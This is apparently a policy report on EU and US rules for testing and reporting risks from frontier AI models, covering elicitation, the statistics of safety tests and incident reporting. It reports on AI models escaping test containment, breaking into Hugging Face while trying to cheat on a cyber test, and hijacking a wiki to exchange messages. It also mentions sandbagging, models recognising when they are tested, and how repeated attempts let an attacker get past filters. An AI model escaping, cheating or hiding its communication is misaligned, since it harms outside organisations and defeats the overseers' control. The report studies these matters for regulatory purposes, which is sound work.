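A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions can look as if it doesn't know the answers. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires that evaluation teams have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This may be a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. The team then tests the safeguards separately.

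Refusals can distort the results of even harmless tests. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, although the questions only involved harmless tasks such as counting objects or reading signs. A single refusal spoiled the result for a whole group of questions, so the refusals lowered the model's strictest score by 4.4 percentage points. The Code requires an engineering budget for finding refusals and software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators can also count every refusal as a success, which gives an upper estimate of the model's ability.

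Where appropriate, the team should also see the model's written reasoning and its internal calculations. Such access means more people handle a version of the model without its protections, so the developer must add suitable security measures.

Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a widely used evaluation method, and three years of work in the field. A team of programmers with no biologist would struggle to meet this standard for biological weapons, because it couldn't tell a laboratory protocol that would work from one that only looks plausible.

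The Code also requires enough computing power for long tests and repeats, and enough time to design, run and analyse them. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This constrains developers, who now release models every few weeks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides an example of current practice. The outside biosecurity testers got access on 26 October, including to a variant without biological safeguards, and delivered their final report on 13 November, a period of 15 working days counting both dates.

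### What the state laws leave open

The laws in California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent of Appendix 3. They leave the choice of tests to the developer's safety framework, and they don't specify how hard testers must try to elicit dangerous abilities, which version of the model to test, or how long to spend testing it.

A developer takes on more legal risk when it commits to more ambitious testing in its framework. A developer that promises to test for biological risk with 50 multiple-choice questions keeps its promise if it asks them and reports the answers honestly, even if the test reveals little. One that promises a month of expert red-teaming would be in breach if it stopped after three weeks.

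One reasonable argument for leaving the method open is that benchmarks go out of date quickly. A statute that named one in 2025 would probably now require a test that every leading model passes. The Code avoids this problem by setting quality standards for tests without naming particular ones. It also sets no pass marks, unlike China's rules for generative AI. The gap between European and American requirements may be smaller in practice than it looks, since a developer that has signed the Code and sells the same model in both places has little reason to test it twice.

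### Light tests first, deeper tests when needed

Applying Appendix 3 in full to every version of a model would be very expensive. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and again when certain changes occur, and it lets the developer reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. In between, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time training compute doubles. These evaluations do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. If the results are worrying, the developer must investigate further or carry out another full assessment.

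In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain the legal reasoning behind this approach. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity. EU law requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate to the specific risk and follow sound measurement practice. A test on which every model scores 99%, or every model scores zero, does not detect meaningful changes in ability.

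Under the necessity requirement, the regulator should not demand a test if a cheaper or less intrusive one would be at least as informative. Finally, the test's burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit, given the model's likely risk and the company's size. The paper also considers whether the developer created the constraint itself. For example, a developer that left only two days for testing before a fixed launch date would struggle to argue that a two-week test is excessive.

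Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run and gives the model a lot of help, including the section of code that contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most to run. A regulator might ask for HonestCyberEval first and require one of the other two only if there were signs of higher risk.

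The approach works because failing an easy test is often more informative than passing it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models can carry out a serious cyberattack, and 99 of these pass the easy test, along with half of the 900 harmless models.

| | Pass the easy test | Fail the easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless models | 450 | 450 |
| Share that is dangerous | 18% | 0.2% |

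If a model fails the test, its developer can be fairly confident that the model is harmless and can save the cost of a better test. The developer needs that better test if the model passes, because a pass doesn't show whether the model is harmful.

This depends on dangerous models almost never failing. If poor elicitation, refusals or sandbagging caused 30 of the 100 dangerous models to fail, about 6% of the models that failed would be dangerous, roughly 28 times the earlier share. This could happen because the Code exempts the light tests from its rules on elicitation. The full assessment before release provides some protection, but a developer may already be using the model internally by then.

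Light tests may save little for the most advanced models, because these models pass most easy tests and their developers soon have to move on to the expensive ones. The savings are likely to be greater for companies somewhat behind the frontier. Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that there is not yet an agreed way to measure how informative an evaluation is or to weigh that against its burden. Until there is one, regulators will have to rely largely on judgement.

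### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 dangerous requests to its model and the model refuses every one. It is tempting to conclude that the safeguards always work. To see what the result actually supports, let *p* be the true probability of failure on each request. If the requests are independent, the probability of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

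(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
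|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The calculation gives only the highest plausible failure rate at the 95% confidence level, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. If the model fails once in 1,000 tests, this limit rises to about 0.47%.

These limits are not very reassuring for a popular service. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note added after publication, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

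The same arithmetic can help an attacker. If a filter fails on 0.3% of requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A developer can reduce this risk by closing accounts that make repeated attempts, which is one reason to assess safeguards together instead of judging the filter alone.

Ordinary scores also have a margin of error. In the worked case on cyber offence, the model solved 44 of 100 hacking challenges, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 54%. Chance alone could therefore use up the developer's ten-point safety margin, leaving none of it to cover poor elicitation or improvements after release.

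### Small error rates add up over long tasks

Models increasingly work as agents that carry out many steps in a row. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing ten steps is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So an agent with a high score on single steps would fail two in five of these tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

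The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. An agent may do better than this if it checks its work, or worse if it builds on an early mistake. Developers therefore need to test whole tasks as well as individual steps.

A model that can answer questions about each stage of a cyberattack may still be unable to carry out the whole attack. But if it can tell when a step has failed and try again, it is much more likely to succeed. A long quiz on hacking is therefore a poor way to estimate the danger compared with a test in which the model has to break into a computer system.

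### Test items are rarely independent

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often write a few dangerous requests and reword each one many times. Suppose they turn 50 requests into 1,000 prompts, with 20 versions of each. In the extreme case where all 20 versions succeed or fail together, they have run only 50 independent tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 6%, not 0.3%. Prompts can also resemble each other because the same person wrote them or they all come from the same public data set.

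*Humanity's First Exam* shows how failures cluster. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, in 136 groups of four similar questions. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model tried every prompt six times, without tools. The researchers calculated how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four prompts in a group four times.

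The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

The stricter scores would have been even lower if failures had been independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so independent failures would have given it a score of about 70% (0.978^16), but it scored 92.4%. Its errors were concentrated on a small number of prompts that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

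A developer testing safeguards therefore learns less from repeating a prompt than from writing a new one. Even small changes to a prompt can help. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one prompt that caused it, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who used only one of those three would have missed the problem.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. People answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. A model that miscounts mugs does not necessarily have unreliable safeguards. The study is better evidence about measurement, since it shows how much a single-try score can miss even when it is nearly perfect.

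A deeper problem with applying the rule of three to misuse is that the rule assumes the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Attackers look for the few requests that work and then share them, so a weakness that affects one prompt in a million can be widely exploited within days. Adversarial testing is therefore needed alongside random sampling, even though it can't produce a neat failure rate.

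### High test scores and real help

A statistically sound test can still measure the wrong thing. Many biology benchmarks ask a model questions written by experts, and the best models now outscore experts on several of them. Regulators are more interested in whether a model would help an untrained person make a weapon.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results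 didn't know which group each participant was in.

Only 5.2% of people with language models and 6.6% of those without completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8% against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. That group also got further through most of the individual steps.

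The participants' experience suggests why models with good benchmark scores didn't help more. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. For one task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

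However, the trial does not rule out that the models gave meaningful help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than double the success rate.

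The result also applies only to novices and to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since a trained biologist might get much more help from the same model, and novices might learn more from later models. The trial is therefore not evidence that the models of December 2026 are safe.

The trial shows how hard it is to get good evidence in time for a release. Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but this one took eight weeks in the laboratory, twice the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. A developer that waited for such a study before every release would fall far behind its rivals. It might be more realistic to run large trials occasionally and use them to work out what scores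 on faster tests mean in practice.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports of GPT-6.2 Astra. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Monitoring and safety margins

Supporters of required testing can accept all of these criticisms and still argue that the tests are worth running. A flawed test can reveal a serious danger. If a model with its filters on explains how to make a nerve agent, that one answer is enough to show that the filters are inadequate. A model that clearly fails simple hacking tasks, even after testers have tried hard to help it succeed, is unlikely to take down a power grid. Tests are least informative when a model is capable and its safeguards nearly always work.

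For these cases, the Code also requires the safety margin to account for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards and for the accuracy of similar past assessments, in addition to under-elicitation and later improvements to the model. If a developer's last three models were better at hacking than its tests had indicated, the developer should leave a wider margin for the next one. The Code doesn't specify how wide, so the value of this protection depends on whether the AI Office challenges margins that are too small.

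Monitoring after release can find failures too rare to appear in a test. Suppose safeguards fail on 0.3% of the requests they are supposed to stop, a rate that 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out. A million such requests would produce about 3,000 failures. Even if the developer notices only one in a hundred, it will have 30 cases to investigate. Under Measure 3.5, developers must gather information about how their models behave in use. The European Commission's examples of methods include feedback from users, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of online forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The findings can lead to a new full assessment.

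Monitoring works best for harm that is frequent, visible and reversible. A developer can discover that its model has been giving bad medical advice and correct it within days, but it can't learn by trial and error how often its model helps someone start an epidemic. Models are also getting harder to monitor, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

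A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to see how people use the model, and it can't recall downloaded copies. Nearly all of the protection then has to come from the tests before release and the safety margin. A developer planning to publish weights should therefore test more thoroughly and leave a wider margin than one that keeps the model on its own servers.

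## What must developers report to the European Union, and when?

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice sends the European Commission four kinds of document about a model with systemic risk: a notification that the model has crossed the compute threshold, a safety framework, a Model Report on that model's risks and tests, and a report on any serious incident. The AI Act sets a fixed deadline only for the notification, which is due within two weeks. The Code sets the other deadlines. The developer can release the model without waiting for approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the Office can intervene if it objects.

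### One model through the EU calendar

Suppose a company learns on 1 February 2027 that a training run will take its next model past 10^25 FLOP. It plans to release the model on 1 June. Article 52 of the Act and the European Commission's Code would give it these dates:

| Latest date | What the company must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold |
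| 15 March | Confirm its safety framework | Four weeks after notifying |
| 22 March | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| During development | Run lighter tests | At points the framework sets in advance |
| Before 1 June | Finish a full risk assessment | Before release |
| 1 June | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 1 December | Update the Model Report | Every six months for the company's most capable models |
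| 1 June 2028 | Review the framework | Every 12 months after release |

A company has confirmed its framework once the people responsible for approving it have given their approval. It must also confirm the framework at least two weeks before release, which matters if the release follows soon after the notification. To release its model on 22 March, the company in the example would have to confirm the framework by 8 March.

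Besides risk tiers and safeguards, the framework must state when the lighter tests will take place and who is responsible for each part of the work. It must also forecast when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it. If a developer expects to reach its next cyber tier in early 2028, the AI Office can ask in 2027 which safeguards will be ready.

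In the yearly review, the company checks whether the framework is adequate for the models it expects to develop and use over the next 12 months. It also lists each time it failed to follow the framework, explains why, and plans how to avoid further failures. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the list of failures. A serious incident, a near miss or a weakening of the safeguards can require an earlier review.

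### What the Model Report contains

The Model Report has five main parts:

- a description of the model, including how the company trained it, how people will use it, which versions exist and what it should refuse to do
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and how it made the decision to proceed
- the evidence, including the risks it identified, the test results, the safeguards and their limitations
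- any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no external evaluator took part
- anything about the model that changes the wider risks, such as a more efficient training method or written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

The developer must also state the conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. For example, it might argue that its model is safe to release because the model solves only 25% of a set of hacking challenges and its filters stop most attempts at misuse. It could then state that a score above 40% with new tools, or a widely shared prompt that gets past the filters, would undermine this argument. If either happened, the developer would have to update the report. Stating the conditions in advance makes it harder for the developer to dismiss unfavorable evidence later.

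For each relevant evaluation, the report must explain how the testers ran and scored it, how they elicited the model's full ability, and, where applicable, how the results compare with human performance. The company must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so that officials can see how much of the safety case depends on the safeguards.

The developer also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can see from five samples what a test looks like, but they could easily miss a fault. If a software bug spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would have a 41% chance of including a spoiled run (1 − 0.9^5). If it spoiled 1% of them, the chance would be about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 100 samples would raise the chance in the 1% case to 63%.

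Finally, the report describes in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ. This description may be the AI Office's best source of information about models that a company uses only internally. The Code ties the Model Report to a model's release, so a company that never releases its strongest model may never have to submit a report on it.

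A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The company must still promptly provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risks. In the example, the full report could arrive as late as 22 June, so officials might see the detailed test results three weeks after customers started using the model.

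The Code lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, provide less detail if they lack the staff or money for a full report. Because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, the Code allows less detail only as far as the company's size requires, and these companies must still assess the risks.

### When the company must assess the model again

A Model Report describes the model at one moment, so a new tool or further training can quickly make the report outdated. The company must update it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. The Code's examples include changes in the model's abilities or in how people use it, a serious incident with a similar model, and a better test that casts doubt on earlier results.

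The deadline depends on what caused the change. If the company changes the model, for instance by connecting it to tools that let it control a computer, and this weakens the original case for accepting the risks, the company must complete a new full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. If outside researchers discover a problem, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it.

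A company must provide the six-month update even if nothing has gone wrong, but only for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Frontier developers release new models so often that the second exception could apply regularly. The AI Office would then get a report on the new model but no routine update on the previous model, which millions of people might still be using.

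There is also an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. The company must show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenarios and, broadly, scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of dangerous abilities. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing chatbot might qualify. The company then doesn't have to provide a six-month update for the model or publish a summary of its report, but it must justify the comparison to the AI Office.

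This exception saves duplicate work, but if a light test misses a new ability, the company could wrongly skip the deeper ones.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
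|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If an agent breaks into another firm's server on 1 March and its developer finds out on 20 March, the first report is due by 25 March. This avoids punishing a company for what it couldn't have known, but gives a company with poor monitoring more time. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring developers to look for incidents, including in police reports, the media and research papers, and to tell users and other companies how to report them.

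The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. It can leave gaps if the company says what it doesn't yet know. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report analyzes the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

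The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers might advise it to delay filing until it was certain.

It is less clear which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition, written for finished AI systems, lists harms such as deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches but doesn't specify how severe a breach must be. If an agent gets into another organisation's system but does no damage, the incident could count as a serious breach or as a near miss, which developers must record but usually don't have to report separately.

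### What the public sees

The AI Office receives far more than the public does. A signatory must give the office its framework without redactions, and its Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Article 55, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires the authorities to keep this information confidential, including any trade secrets.

Companies must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards in general terms. Companies may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would help people get around their safeguards. The Code does not require them to publish incident reports.

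Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to explain a nerve agent would help others do the same. But it is much harder to justify hiding how many times the testers tried or how long they had, since an attacker would gain little from those details.

### A voluntary code and binding duties

Every developer of a model with systemic risk must comply with Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary and is one way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

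The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included the large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were smaller companies with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter had little effect on them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

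A company that hasn't signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company could compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. Meta, which hasn't signed, doesn't have to submit a Model Report or follow the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. But it must evaluate its most advanced models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and be able to prove all this. The guidelines also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing is probably less work for a company that already does most of what the Code requires.

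xAI signed only the safety chapter of the code of practice. This makes little difference to the reports in this calendar, since they all come from that chapter or the Act. xAI has to find its own way of showing that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus but did not change this timetable. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the enforcement powers that began on 2 August.

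Technical standards could eventually replace the Code as the usual way to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55, developers may rely on a code of practice until an official European standard is published. Developers who follow such a standard would be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. No such standard exists yet, so the Code remains the most detailed guide.

### The Commission's powers

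The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish a developer that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand information and documents
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it, using independent experts if it wishes
- require a developer to reduce a risk or correct a breach
- restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it
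- impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with 20 billion euros in turnover could face a fine of up to 600 million euros, and a start-up with 10 million euros in turnover could in theory be fined 15 million. The Commission must consider the seriousness of the breach and any commitments the company made under the Code, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum for submitting a form late.

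Developers may fear restrictions on a model more than a fine. A company that earns billions from a new model might be willing to pay 3% of its turnover, but it would lose its European customers if it had to withdraw the model. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that promise legally binding and close the case.

The Commission can also get information from sources other than developers. It has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to risks and advise it on evaluation methods.

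The AI Office's staffing is a weakness. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those staff have to read the frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, and run any evaluations of their own. A Model Report may contain hundreds of results, and a developer can release its next model before officials have studied the report on the previous one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

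### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data, according to *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a summary in the incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described the incident as a sign that capable models can be a security risk even during research.

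Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that summer. One of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but its handling of other incidents is harder to assess. In September, independent security researchers wrote that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September), a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

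News reports conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited the Commission as saying that it had, and called this the first serious-incident report since enforcement began. Both could be partly right if OpenAI filed only after the Commission publicly warned developers in early September to take reporting seriously.

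Whether these cases had to be reported depends largely on the meaning of "serious". OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its account of RubyGems is correct. But if the researchers are right, the agents tried to break into a service that many programmers rely on, and only luck or good defences prevented a breach. A regulator would want to know about such an attempt, but the Code clearly requires a prompt report only once the harm is serious.

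### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received formal requests for information (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name them. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor their models after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

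Companies must answer these requests. If one doesn't, the Commission can issue a further request and then fine the company for failing to respond.

According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control, and Virkkunen gave the opening remarks. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that she argued the same day that the Act was perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (Noovo Info, 2026), an Agence France-Presse story of 14 October, described a broader EU concern that fierce competition leaves companies too little time and money to test their models properly.

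Also on 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisations.

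By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It had not accused either company of breaking the law or announced any penalty.

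### Does the research exemption cover testing before release?

Any case against the two companies must address an exemption for research. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before release. Since both incidents happened during testing, some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them.

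In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters points out that the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models on the market, while the model at the centre of this incident was unreleased and the test was internal. He considers the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. On this reading, the EU has no clear right to be told about the incidents that reveal the most about new dangers.

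The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, objects that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. The OECD's summary lists GPT-5.6 Sol among several models that escaped. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) likewise concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

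If that is right, the duty to report could depend on which models happened to be in the test. Suppose two agents escape together and break into a hospital's computers, one running on a model released last month and the other on a model due for release next month. The developer would probably have to report the incident because of the first agent. If the second agent had escaped alone and done the same damage, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

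The wording of Article 55 also supports the Commission's position. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use, and the word "development" would have little effect if the duty began only at release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Code's reporting rules cover that entire life. However, neither the guidelines nor the Code can override the Act, and a court might read "development" to cover only work on models that the developer later releases, or further work on models already on the market.

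Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of AI systems outside a laboratory, such as testing a medical tool in a working clinic. The Commission could argue that the exclusion applies because Hugging Face is part of the real world, but it would be a stretch to apply the phrase to an agent that left its test environment without permission.

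The Commission may be able to act without winning this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market and must protect them. If an experimental agent can escape from a company's test environment, it might also be able to reach the weights of a released model. The Commission could therefore ask whether the companies' security was good enough for the models already on sale. Its first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, which are all relevant to released models. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although the exemption would be a more direct obstacle to that claim.

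There is a reasonable case for exempting experiments that stay inside the laboratory from reporting. Researchers deliberately push models into bad behaviour to learn how to prevent it, and a developer that had to report every strange result might run fewer ambitious tests. University laboratories would also struggle with the paperwork. But if an agent enters another organisation's systems, the developer should have to report it, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale.

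Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He suggests that the Commission clarify how developers should report incidents that occur during testing, either through the Code or in guidance on Article 55. That would be quick, and signatories would probably comply. It would have less effect on Meta and other companies that haven't signed the Code, which could still rely on the exemption unless EU legislators changed the Act or a court interpreted the exemption narrowly.

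## What must developers report under United States law?

No federal statute requires developers to test general-purpose models or report the results, so these duties come from state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The developers must also send confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, and report certain incidents within days.

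### The federal duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the results of red-teaming. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule formalising these reports. According to Durán's *US targets AI risks with mandatory reporting*, developers would have reported on their work on frontier models, their cybersecurity, and tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The proposed rule also covered cloud providers, and the department had already run a pilot survey. Federal officials would have received the red-teaming results, whereas California now receives only summaries of developers' risk assessments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised the rule.

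The Trump administration has since tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 and a White House policy framework of March 2026. The framework proposes a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state AI laws, and Hayden gives the RAISE Act as an example of the laws the administration objects to. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and two earlier attempts to pass an override in Congress had failed. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that by June, states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the president's warning.

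### Bills in Congress

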